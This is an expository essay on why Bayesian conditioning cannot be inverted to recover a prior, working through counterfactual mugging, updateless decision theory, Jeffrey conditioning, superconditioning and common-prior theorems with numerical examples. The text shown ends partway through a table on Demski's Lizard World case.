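# Why a prior cannot be recovered by inverting Bayesian conditioning

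## Conditioning, and a choice that depends on the probabilities held before it

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. An agent, meaning anyone or anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, gives each possibility a probability between 0 and 1 that represents its confidence. When the agent learns something, these probabilities should change, and the standard rule for changing them is conditioning. Anyone who knows the old probabilities and the evidence can compute the new ones, but can't work backward from the new ones and the evidence to the old. For most purposes this doesn't matter. But decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose, have found choices whose value depends on how likely the agent once thought certain possibilities were, even though it now knows they are false.

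### Worlds, prior and posterior

A world is one complete way things might be. No two worlds can both be actual, and together they cover every possibility the agent considers. The agent's probabilities for the worlds are never negative and sum to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent gives the worlds before it learns a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set it gives them afterwards.

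Conditioning turns the prior into the posterior in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. The agent first sets the probability of every world incompatible with the evidence to zero. It then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1.

Suppose a woman has lost her key and thinks of four places it could be. Her coat hangs in the hall, her car is in the street and her office is across town. She then learns that the key is somewhere in the house.

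| World: the key is in the | Prior | After zeroing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| kitchen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| car | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| office | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The common factor is 1/0.60. The coat was twice as likely as the kitchen and stays twice as likely, which seems right, since the news that the key is in the house favours neither place over the other. Michael Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, writes the rule as a formula for any hypothesis H and evidence E:

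P_new(H) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E), provided that P_old(E) is above zero.

The car and the office are the excluded worlds. Before the news, the woman thought the car three times as likely as the office and one and a half times as likely as the kitchen. These ratios are examples of lost weights, the prior probabilities of the excluded worlds relative to one another and to the worlds that remain. The posterior column has only a zero for each excluded world, and would have the same zeros whatever the lost weights had been.

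Exclusion depends on what the agent has become certain of, which may be false. Rescorla argues that a good statement of the rule should cover such misplaced certainty, because scientists and everyone else routinely condition on fallible observations. If the key is in the car, the woman has excluded the actual world. Either way, she will search the house in the same order, starting with the coat, and nothing she does there depends on how probable she once thought the car was compared with the office.

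### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, described a case in which a lost weight matters a great deal. Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. Because the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict the agent's response to the request even when it never makes the request. The agent believes all of this, with good reason, and knows that the coin landed tails.

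Nesov rules out several simple reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains no reputation by paying. It first heard of the game after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that even under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, practically no other branch contains a copy of the agent collecting the prize.

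There are two worlds, heads and tails. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation it might face. The agent has a decision to make only when Omega asks for money, so there are two policies.

| Policy | Result in tails world | Result in heads world | Expected value under the prior | Expected value under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
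| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, each world has probability 0.5, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Under the posterior, tails has probability 1 and heads has probability 0, so paying is worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100. Both calculations are correct and use the same payoffs, differing only in the probabilities.

An agent that heard of the game before the toss could commit itself to paying. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and the agent refuses. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent that consults only its posterior will pay. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, people agree that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so, but disagree about an agent that never had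 the chance. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two leading accounts of rational choice, imply that it should keep its money, while some people hold that it should pay as if it had committed itself. Those who would refuse see no reason to act on a prior that the agent no longer holds.

The problem can arise without a superhuman predictor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. A scoring rule rewards Bob for stating his honest opinion, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

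Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she would lose a full dollar with a high card. Before the draw, this policy therefore has an expected loss of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob states p = 0.5 and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. Once Alice has seen the low card, she can justify hiding it only by what would have happened with a high card, a possibility she has now ruled out.

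### Updateless choice

To choose updatelessly is to do what the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior prescribes, whatever the agent has learned since. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. As a formula, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility that an agent with policy π gets in w. When it then makes an observation, it looks up what the chosen policy prescribes for that observation and does it. An agent that conditions first would put P(w | E), the posterior, in place of P(w), and every excluded world would fall out of the sum. With dollars as utility, the formula gives $4,950 for paying Omega and nothing for refusing.

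In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a slightly more general version, in which the probability of a world may depend on the agent's policy. The two versions agree for the mugging, because the agent's policy does not affect how the fair coin lands. *Understanding Trust* traces the word "updateless" to the use of the prior where other theories would use updated probabilities.

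The theory goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published on LessWrong five months after Nesov's post. Dai describes the agent as a program that receives an input and must return an output. The agent considers the programs that the universe might be, works out what each possible output would lead to in each one, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. He notes that the agent does not need to set the probabilities of some of those programs to zero and renormalise the rest. His first worked example is counterfactual mugging with the sides of the coin swapped, where the weights are .5 and .5 because Dai wrote them into the agent's goal.

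His first version chose the best response to each observation separately, which could lead to a poor choice. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but it gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects that it would have taken the $10 in the other case, it takes the $10 in this one too. In February 2010 Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a whole policy at once, as in the formula above. This agent always takes the $20.

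Others had proposed choosing among policies before Dai. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) credit David Gauthier with advocating the idea in 1994 and list Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) among the others who took it up before him. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a similar proposal by Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff's agent plans all its future decisions to maximise its current expected utility, then sticks to the plan.

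In ordinary cases an updateless agent behaves just like one that conditions. Dai's second example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red and is scored on accuracy. Dai's agent, which never conditions, chooses the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. That policy is to give the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Conditioning gives the same probabilities. The two methods agree because the agent's answer after a red first ball does not affect its score in any order that begins with a white one. With Omega's coin, however, the agent's action on tails determines what Omega pays on heads.

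Soares and Fallenstein therefore hold that conditioning is usually the best policy, and that where the two methods differ, the updateless agent, which chooses among policies, does better. "Better" here means better on average across worlds, and that average depends on whose weights are used. Someone who already knows that the coin landed tails, and counts only the tails world, will find the updateless agent $100 poorer.

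### An agent that has already conditioned

An agent that has been updateless from the start can easily find the weights. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes an agent that begins with a distribution of weights over possible universes and never updates it, so when the coin lands tails, the agent's calculation still gives heads a weight of 0.5. Such an agent could even forget the weights. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister) explains that the search for the best policy depends on no input, so the agent can carry it out once, remember which policy won and do no further calculation.

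Suppose an agent has always conditioned, as most Bayesians advise, and has kept only its current probabilities. It sees the coin land tails and conditions on that. Then somebody persuades it that updateless choice is correct. It understands the formula and knows every payoff, but it no longer has P. If it uses its current probabilities, 1 for tails and 0 for heads, the formula gives −$100 for paying, so the agent refuses, as it would have before it was persuaded.

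In Nesov's story, the missing number seems to be supplied. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, asks where the 0.5s in the calculation came from and answers that Omega said the coin was fair. The agent happens to have kept this testimony about the coin. Most evidence arrives without any such statement. The woman who learns that her key is in the house, for example, does not also learn how likely the office used to be.

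Without help of that sort, the agent cannot tell what it ought to do. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* observed that an agent built for a world in which the coin lands tails, with a prior that never covered heads, has no need to pay. A second agent might start with even odds and then see tails. Both agents are then certain of tails, and they may agree on every other probability as well. Under the updateless formula, the second agent should pay and the first should refuse. An agent that has only its present probabilities cannot tell from them which of the two it is.

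It is also unclear which prior the agent should look for, since it could go back to before any piece of evidence it has learned. Cole Wyeth (2025) reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that a week of conversations with updateless theorists revealed no agreement on how far back to go. Some would go back to a time before the agent existed. *Embedded Agency* adds the condition that the earlier self must have been able to foresee every situation that could arise, which a real agent's earlier self may well have failed to do.

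In the mugging, the agent needs only one part of this, the ratio of the probability of heads to that of tails just before it learned the result. When the prize is a hundred times the price, a rough estimate would be enough. The agent cannot get even a rough estimate from the posterior, so it must use another source, perhaps a note it made at the time or an argument about what the ratio should have been.

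## What conditioning erases and what it keeps

Many priors lead to the same posterior, and a short proof identifies all of them. Suppose an agent has conditioned on evidence E and now has the posterior Q. The priors that lead to Q are exactly those of the form

P = aQ + (1 − a)R,

where a is any number above 0 and up to 1, and R is any probability distribution over the excluded worlds.

Every such prior leads to Q. R assigns probability zero to the worlds in E, so each world w in E has prior probability aQ(w), and together these worlds have probability a. Conditioning on E sets the probability of every world outside E to zero and divides the probability of each world in E by a, which leaves Q(w).

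Every prior P that leads to Q after conditioning on E has the form aQ + (1 − a)R, where a is P(E) and R is a probability distribution over the worlds outside E. Conditioning divides by a, so a must be above zero. For each world w in E, Q(w) = P(w)/a, so P(w) = aQ(w). The worlds outside E share the remaining 1 − a. If a is below 1, dividing their probabilities by 1 − a makes them sum to 1, and the result is R. If a is 1, those worlds had no probability and the R term is zero.

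In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey states the same condition without the formula. If the old and new probabilities of E are both positive, the new distribution comes from conditioning the old one on E exactly when the new distribution gives E probability 1 and both assign the same probabilities conditional on E. Any two priors that match conditional on E therefore yield the same posterior after conditioning on E, even if they otherwise differ.

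With m excluded worlds, R consists of m probabilities that sum to 1, so m − 1 of them can vary freely. The number a can also vary, so conditioning erases m numbers in all. In counterfactual mugging, m is 1, and the erased number is the prior probability of heads.

### Two priors with one posterior

Suppose Nora and Tom are looking for the same key, with different ideas about where it is. Both then learn that it is in the house.

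| World: the key is in the | Nora's prior | Tom's prior | Posterior of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| kitchen | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| car | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 |
| office | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 |

In the formula, Nora has a = 0.5 and an R of 0.8 for the car and 0.2 for the office, so she thought the car four times as likely as the office. Tom has a = 0.1 and an R of 0.1 for the car and 0.9 for the office, so he thought the office nine times as likely as the car. Their posteriors are now identical, so no calculation that uses only the posterior could give the correct prior for each of them.

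The ratio of the coat's probability to the kitchen's was 3 to 2 for both of them before the evidence, and conditioning left it unchanged. The posterior also puts an upper limit on the prior. Since a is at most 1, no world in E can have been more probable before the evidence than after it, so Nora's prior for the coat was at most 0.6.

Statements that are true in some worlds on each side of the line have no such ceiling. Nora once gave "the key is in the coat or the car" a probability of 0.70, and Tom gave it 0.15. Both now give it 0.60. In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, Skyrms says that conditioning loses the relative probabilities of all statements that do not entail the evidence. These include many statements the agent still thinks may be true.

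The probability ratios inside E stay the same only because the agent updates by conditioning. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that these ratios should sometimes change, when an agent who learns that E is true also changes its mind about what makes E true. A posterior reached that way would reveal even less about the prior.

The formula also applies to a lifetime of learning. Weisberg points out in *Varieties of Bayesianism* that conditioning on one piece of evidence and then another gives the same result as conditioning on them in the opposite order, or on both at once. E can therefore stand for everything the agent has ever learned, and m for the number of worlds it has ever excluded. That number never falls, because an agent that conditions can't unlearn anything. *Don't Stop Believing*, a defence of rules for how beliefs should change over time, says that the set of live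 possibilities "only shrinks".

### Dividing by the likelihood

Bayes' theorem relates the posterior to the prior, so one might hope to solve it for the prior. For a world w it reads

P(w | E) = P(w) × P(E | w) / P(E).

The term P(E | w) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if w is actual. Solving for the prior gives

P(w) = P(w | E) × P(E) / P(E | w).

E is either true or false in each world, so each world's likelihood is either 1 or 0. For a world in E, the equation gives the prior as the posterior times P(E). But P(E) here is the probability the agent gave E before updating, and the agent now gives E probability 1. If it uses 1, it gets its posterior back. For an excluded world, the posterior and the likelihood are both zero, so the equation gives 0/0. Any prior multiplied by a likelihood of zero would have become zero.

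The agent also can't go back by conditioning on the opposite of what it learned. Suppose Nora hears that the report was mistaken and the key is outside the house. She would need the probabilities of the car and the office given that news, but she now gives "outside the house" probability zero, so applying the formula for conditioning would mean dividing by zero. Weisberg lists among the standard complaints about the rule that evidence stays certain forever and that the agent can't even take in evidence to the contrary. Skyrms calls the missing operation "deconditionalizing" and says that it is impossible once the information is gone.

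Scientists and doctors often recover a prior by dividing the posterior by the likelihoods. Suppose a doctor tests a patient for an infection. The test is positive with probability 0.9 if the patient is infected and 0.3 if not. After a positive result, the doctor gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Dividing by the likelihoods gives 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for infection and 0.5/0.3 = 1.667 for no infection. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.25 and 0.75, which was the doctor's prior.

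The positive result excluded neither hypothesis, so the doctor never had to divide by zero. But each hypothesis covers more than one world, and the result excluded some of those worlds.

| World | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| infected, test positive | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| infected, test negative | 0.025 | 0 |
| not infected, test positive | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| not infected, test negative | 0.525 | 0 |

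Two worlds are excluded here, so by the earlier count the posterior has lost two numbers. The doctor still has both, because the likelihoods encode them. A likelihood of 0.9 means that a negative test was one ninth as probable as a positive one if the patient is infected, and a likelihood of 0.3 means that it was seven thirds as probable if the patient is not. The doctor can rebuild the whole prior column from these two ratios and the posterior.

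If the doctor had forgotten how reliable the test was, the even posterior would have fit any prior that gave both hypotheses some probability. To recover just the prior odds of infection, the doctor needs only the likelihood ratio, which is 3 to 1. The posterior odds are even, so the prior odds were 1 to 3.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Conditioning requires an agent to become certain of its evidence, which is often unrealistic. Weisberg recounts the example Richard Jeffrey used in 1965 to introduce a less demanding rule. Someone sees a piece of cloth by dim candlelight. It looks red but might be green or blue, so the glimpse changes the probabilities of the three colours without making any of them certain.

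Under this rule, now known as Jeffrey conditioning, the experience sets new probabilities for a list of mutually exclusive possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, which together cover every case. Everything else follows from the old conditional probabilities:

P_new(H) = Σ P_old(H | Eᵢ) × P_new(Eᵢ).

The agent multiplies the probability of every world in Eᵢ by the same factor, P_new(Eᵢ)/P_old(Eᵢ). Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the list is "E" and "not E", with new probabilities 1 and 0.

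Suppose Nora and Tom don't fully trust the person who says the key is in the house, so they raise the probability that it is there only to 0.99.

| World: the key is in the | Nora's new probability | Tom's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| coat | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| kitchen | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| car | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| office | 0.002 | 0.009 |

The two columns now differ. The remaining 0.01 is split between the car and the office in the same ratio as before, 4 to 1 for Nora and 1 to 9 for Tom. To get her prior back, Nora also has to remember the 0.5 that she used to give to "in the house". She multiplies the coat and the kitchen by 0.5/0.99 and the car and the office by 0.5/0.01, which gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. If she had raised "in the house" to probability 1, remembering the 0.5 would have told her that the car and the office once had 0.5 between them, but not how it was split.

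In general, an agent can undo a Jeffrey update if the update gave no possibility on the list a probability of zero and the agent remembers the list and the old probability of each possibility on it. For a list of n possibilities, it needs to remember only n − 1 probabilities, since the last follows from the rest. To undo several updates, the agent needs a separate record for each and must work from the latest back to the earliest, because the order of Jeffrey updates can affect the result.

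An agent that has forgotten the list can infer very little about its prior from its posterior. Weisberg observes that without some restriction on the list and its new probabilities, an agent can get from a given prior to practically any posterior by listing every world separately and choosing each one's new probability. By the same reasoning, a posterior that gives every world nonzero probability is compatible with every prior that does so too.

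Recovering the prior also depends on precision, because when Nora multiplies the figures for the car and the office by 50, she multiplies any error in them too. If she had kept only two decimal places, she would have stored 0.01 for the car and 0 for the office, and would have recovered 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.4 and 0.1.

Very small likelihoods make this much worse. If two hypotheses start at even odds and the evidence has a likelihood of 1 under the first and one in a million under the second, the second ends with a probability of about 0.000001. An agent that stores six decimals can tell only that the true figure was between 0.0000005 and 0.0000015, which puts the second hypothesis's prior between a third and three fifths. If that prior had been below a third, the stored figure would have been zero, and the agent could not have recovered the prior by division.

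Skyrms considers giving an agent a memory by having it reserve a tiny probability for whatever the evidence rules out. He objects that the agent may confuse these leftover probabilities with small probabilities it really means, and that the memory is short. If an agent reserves 0.001 each time it learns one of five independent facts, the worlds that conflict with all five end up with a total probability of 0.001⁵, or one part in a thousand trillion. Skyrms calls the information about such worlds "hopelessly lost" after a few rounds. Exact arithmetic would preserve the ratio between the probabilities of any two of these worlds, but an agent with finite storage would lose it because its precision is limited.

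### Learning that the agent cannot put into words

Nora and Tom know what they learned, but sometimes an agent's probabilities change and it can't say why. Nora might glance at the coat on its hook and become more confident that the key is in it, without being able to describe what she noticed. In 1982 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when such a change could be the result of conditioning on some statement, even one the agent can't express. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) presents their theorem and extends it.

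The agent's worlds are complete only as far as its own distinctions go. A more detailed description would divide each of them into finer cases, and there may be a statement E that is true in some of these cases and false in others. The change from P to Q counts as superconditioning if, in some more detailed description, the cases that make up each world w have total probability P(w) beforehand and Q(w) after conditioning on E. Diaconis and Zabell proved that this is possible exactly when there is a number B, at least 1, such that

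Q(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every world w.

The condition is necessary because the joint probability of w and E can't exceed P(w), and if E has probability 1/B, that joint probability is Q(w)/B. It is sufficient because, given such a B, one can divide each world with positive prior probability so that E is true in a share Q(w)/(B × P(w)) of it. No share exceeds 1 because Q(w) ≤ B × P(w). The parts where E is true then have total probability 1/B, so conditioning on E gives each world probability Q(w).

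When there are finitely many worlds, a large enough B exists unless Q gives a positive probability to a world that had none under P. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no such B even if P gives every world a positive probability. Suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., with P(n) = 3/4ⁿ and Q(n) = 1/2ⁿ. Then Q(n)/P(n) = 2ⁿ/3, which grows without limit. No B is large enough, so conditioning P on a statement could not have produced Q.

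The theorem closely matches the formula for ordinary conditioning. The bound Q(w) ≤ B × P(w) holds for every world w exactly when P = aQ + (1 − a)R, where a = 1/B and R is a distribution over all the worlds. The only difference is that R can now give probability to any world, not just the excluded ones.

This freedom removes most of the information the posterior still gave about the prior. Suppose Nora's posterior is 0.6 for the coat and 0.4 for the kitchen, and nobody knows what she learned. Her prior could have been 0.1 for the coat, 0.7 for the kitchen and 0.1 for each of the other two places. A B of 6 satisfies the condition. The unknown statement would then be true in every case where the key is in the coat, in about a tenth of those where it is in the kitchen, and in none of the others. The posterior therefore fixes the prior ratio of coat to kitchen only for someone who knows that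 Nora learned "the key is in the house" and nothing more. Anyone else can conclude only that her prior gave both places some probability.

Huttegger warns that a suitable statement may exist only as a mathematical artefact, corresponding to nothing the agent could have observed. In one of his examples, an agent may end up with either of two posteriors, each of which assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent having the other. The agent is badly wrong about its own beliefs, yet its change of belief can still count as superconditioning. The theorem therefore shows which priors are mathematically possible, but some of them may not fit any sensible history of learning.

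### Posteriors for evidence the agent did not receive

A single posterior constrains the prior very little. Huttegger extends the theorem to the set of posteriors an agent might have reached by learning different things. A more detailed description can represent the change from the prior to each of these posteriors as conditioning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. Each weight is then the probability of receiving the corresponding evidence.

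Game theorists already had a similar result. Samet's *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) considers agents that each learn which of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence is true. An agent has one posterior for each piece it might receive. Samet observes that the agent's possible priors are exactly the mixtures (weighted averages) of these posteriors.

Say that Nora was going to learn whether or not the key is in the house. Had she learned that it is not, her posterior would have been 0.8 for the car and 0.2 for the office. Her possible priors are then

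P = a × (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) + (1 − a) × (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2).

This is the first formula with the unknown R replaced by the posterior she would have had. Only a is still unknown, whereas two numbers were unknown before. With k possible pieces of evidence, k − 1 numbers are unknown, however many worlds there are. The result doesn't help when the evidence reveals exactly which world is actual, as the coin does in counterfactual mugging. The two posteriors are then certainty of heads and certainty of tails, and every possible prior is a mixture of those.

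A second agent who began with the same prior can supply what the first agent's conditioning erased. Suppose Eve and Adam both know that a key is in the coat, the kitchen or the car. Eve learns whether it is in the house, and Adam learns whether it is in the coat.

| Evidence | Coat | Kitchen | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve learns: in the house | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Eve learns: not in the house | 0 | 0 | 1 |
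| Adam learns: in the coat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam learns: not in the coat | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Eve's first posterior gives the coat and the kitchen probabilities in the ratio 2 to 3. Adam's last gives the kitchen and the car probabilities in the ratio 3 to 5. If they had a common prior, it must have given the coat, the kitchen and the car probabilities in the ratio 2 to 3 to 5, which makes them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In Samet's terms, Eve's possible priors form one line and Adam's form another, and the lines cross only at that point.

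Samet (1998) proves in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* that this holds generally. There is at most one common prior over any set of worlds linked by overlapping evidence, provided each posterior gives some probability to every world its evidence leaves open. Here the kitchen is the link, because Eve can't tell it from the coat and Adam can't tell it from the car. If both had learned only whether the key is in the house, nothing would connect the car to the other two places, and the car's prior weight would stay unknown.

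The same paper gives a way to calculate the common prior from what the agents believe now. In Samet's story, someone asks Adam and Eve what return they expect on a stock, then asks each what answer they expect the other gave, and so on. If they have a common prior, the answers converge to the stock's expected return under that prior.

The procedure also works for the key. Suppose the key is in the coat, so that Eve knows it is in the house and Adam knows exactly where it is. Both are certain that it is not in the car. Eve still expects Adam to give the car a probability of 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375, because as far as she knows, the key might be in the kitchen, in which case Adam would not have ruled out the car. If they continue taking turns estimating each other's last estimate, Eve's next two answers are 0.469 and 0.492. Her answers approach 0.5, the prior probability that the key is in the car.

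To make these estimates, Eve must know what Adam would have believed if he had learned that the key was not in the coat. In fact he learned that it was, and she can't use his actual posterior or her own instead because both give the car zero probability.

If the key is in the kitchen, Eve and Adam can recover the whole prior from their actual posteriors, without asking what anyone would have believed if the key were elsewhere. Eve's posterior gives the relative weights of coat and kitchen, and Adam's gives those of kitchen and car. More generally, agents with a common prior can use their actual posteriors to recover the weight of any world that at least one of them still considers possible. For a world they have all excluded, they need posteriors from situations that did not occur. In counterfactual mugging, a friend who shared the agent's prior and hasn't yet heard how the coin landed could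 supply the weight of heads, but someone who knows the result could not.

Even when a prior cannot be recovered, two agents' posteriors can be tested for whether they could have come from a common one. Samet shows that they are compatible with a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which both agents would expect to gain, whatever evidence they received. If Eve thinks a coin is 60 percent likely to land heads, Adam thinks it is 30 percent likely, and neither will learn anything about it, both expect to profit from an even-money bet with Eve backing heads, so no common prior could have led to their beliefs.

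Passing this test does not show that the agents ever agreed, because the ratios always fit when there is only one link between each pair of neighbouring places. Suppose Eve started with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the coat, the kitchen and the car, and Adam with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Eve's evidence still leaves coat and kitchen at 2 to 3, while Adam's now leaves kitchen and car at 3 to 2. These ratios combine as 2 to 3 to 2, which gives a common prior of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29 that neither of them held.

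Huttegger notes that the two sets of posteriors may also belong to a single agent at two different times. But an agent that only ever conditions can't fill the roles of both Eve and Adam and recover its prior from its own beliefs on different days. Each piece of evidence divides up the worlds that earlier evidence left open and never brings back a world that was excluded, so the agent's later posteriors can't link worlds that its earlier evidence separated.

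## Which lost weights a policy choice needs, and how precisely

Conditioning erases one number for every excluded world, but an agent rarely needs all of them to make a choice. To choose between two policies, A and B, it only has to know which one has the higher expected utility under the prior. Let Δ(w) be the gain in world w from following A rather than B. Policy A is better if the sum of P(w) × Δ(w) over all worlds is positive, and B is better if the sum is negative. Any prior that leads to the posterior Q has the form aQ + (1 − a)R, so the sum equals

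a·E_Q[Δ] + (1 − a)·E_R[Δ].

Here E_Q[Δ] is the average gain over the worlds that remain, weighted by the posterior, and E_R[Δ] is the average over the excluded worlds, weighted by R. An agent that knows what each policy leads to can still calculate E_Q[Δ]. It can't calculate E_R[Δ] because it no longer has R, and it also lacks the prior probability of its evidence, a.

For most choices, neither gap matters. When the woman looking for her key decides whether to try the coat or the kitchen first, Δ is zero in the car and office worlds, so the sum reduces to a·E_Q[Δ]. Since a is positive, she can work out its sign from her posterior.

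An excluded world matters only if the agent's policy for its present situation would have made a difference there. Dividing the sum by a makes it easier to see what the agent needs to know about such worlds:

E_Q[Δ] + Σ (P(w)/a) × Δ(w),

where the sum now runs over the excluded worlds. For each excluded world in which Δ is not zero, the agent needs the ratio of that world's prior probability to the combined prior probability of the worlds that remain. It may have excluded billions of worlds and need this ratio for only one of them.

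Even that ratio is unnecessary if E_Q[Δ] and E_R[Δ] are both positive or both negative, because the sum then has the same sign for every a. If A loses an average of L in the remaining worlds and gains an average of G in the excluded ones, A is better exactly when the excluded worlds' total prior probability was above L/(L + G).

### How rough an estimate can be

In counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 in the tails world and gains $10,000 in the heads world. If h is the prior probability of heads, the expected gain from paying is 10,100h − 100 dollars. With dollars as utility, paying is therefore right when h is above 1/101, or just under 1 percent.

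| Prior probability of heads | Expected gain from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$100 | Refuse |
| 0.001 | −$89.90 | Refuse |
| 1/101 | $0 | Either |
| 0.02 | $102 | Pay |
| 0.1 | $910 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| 0.9 | $8,990 | Pay |

Suppose the agent's prior for heads was 0.5. If it later reconstructs that prior as 0.05, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but it still pays, so the error costs it nothing. If it reconstructs the prior as 0.005, it refuses to pay, and the error costs it $4,950 in expectation.

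An agent that pays when it should have refused loses at most $100 in expectation, while one that refuses when it should have paid can lose almost $10,000. Both mistakes cost little when the true prior probability is near the threshold. If the estimate differs from the true prior probability by e, the expected loss is at most (L + G) × e, which is $10,100 × e here.

An agent may also be able to narrow its prior down to a range. If it knows only that it once gave heads a probability between 0.02 and 0.9, it should pay, because paying has a positive expected gain under every prior in that range. When more than one world is excluded, the agent similarly has to check only the extreme priors. The expected gain under a weighted average of two priors is the same weighted average of their expected gains, so if paying has a positive expected gain under both, it also does under every mixture of them.

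If the range includes the threshold, the agent needs some way to weigh the candidates. Suppose it believes its prior probability for heads was either 0 or 1/2 but doesn't remember which. If it averages the two, weighted by its confidence in each, it will pay whenever its confidence in 1/2 exceeds 2/101, or about 2 percent. But the updateless formula doesn't include this averaging step, because it uses the prior the agent actually had.

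The margin is wide because Omega offers far more than it asks for. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* describes a version with equal stakes, in which Omega looks at a marble in an urn. If the marble is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units of utility, and if it is red, Omega gives 1,000 units to an agent that would have paid on blue. This makes the threshold one half. The agent has investigated the marble's colour for years, and its probability has gone up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the question without the agent's knowledge, and Omega now shows the agent the price history.

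Suppose the agent's probability for red was 0.45 one year and 0.55 the next. It should refuse if it uses the earlier figure and pay if it uses the later one. A rough estimate is no longer enough to decide, and even perfect records don't determine which figure to use. But the wrong choice loses little when the decision is this close. If 0.55 is the right figure, refusing loses 100 units in expectation, a tenth of what Omega asks for.

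*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, has an example with a similarly narrow margin. People build a powerful machine without knowing whether they value puppies or rainbows, and the machine soon finds out. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Demski also supposes that their values are "nosy neighbors", meaning that if people value rainbows, they care just as much about rainbows in the world where they would have valued puppies, and the same goes for puppies.

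Under even odds, a policy of always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, always making puppies has 90, and making whatever people turn out to value has 95. A machine that chooses updatelessly therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. At that point, its choice has the same structure as the mugging. Making rainbows loses 90 in the actual world and gains 100 in the rainbow world it has ruled out, so it is right if the prior probability of the rainbow world was above 90/190, or about 0.474. The best policy is to make rainbows in both worlds if that prior is 0.50 and puppies in both if it is 0.47, so an error of three percentage points can change what the machine makes in both worlds.

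### Excluded worlds that reward the opposite policy

The threshold of 1/101 assumes that heads is the only excluded world in which paying makes a difference. In 2024 Abram Demski described a case in which another excluded world also matters. An agent initially assigns a 50 percent probability to ending up in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards there richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on its updated beliefs, a policy that includes refusing to pay Omega. The agent then finds itself on Earth, where Omega tells it about the coin and asks for $100.

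Suppose the lizards' reward is worth $10,000.

| World | Prior | Gain from a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, tails | 0.25 | −$100 |
| Earth, heads | 0.25 | +$10,000 |
| Lizard World | 0.50 | −$10,000 |

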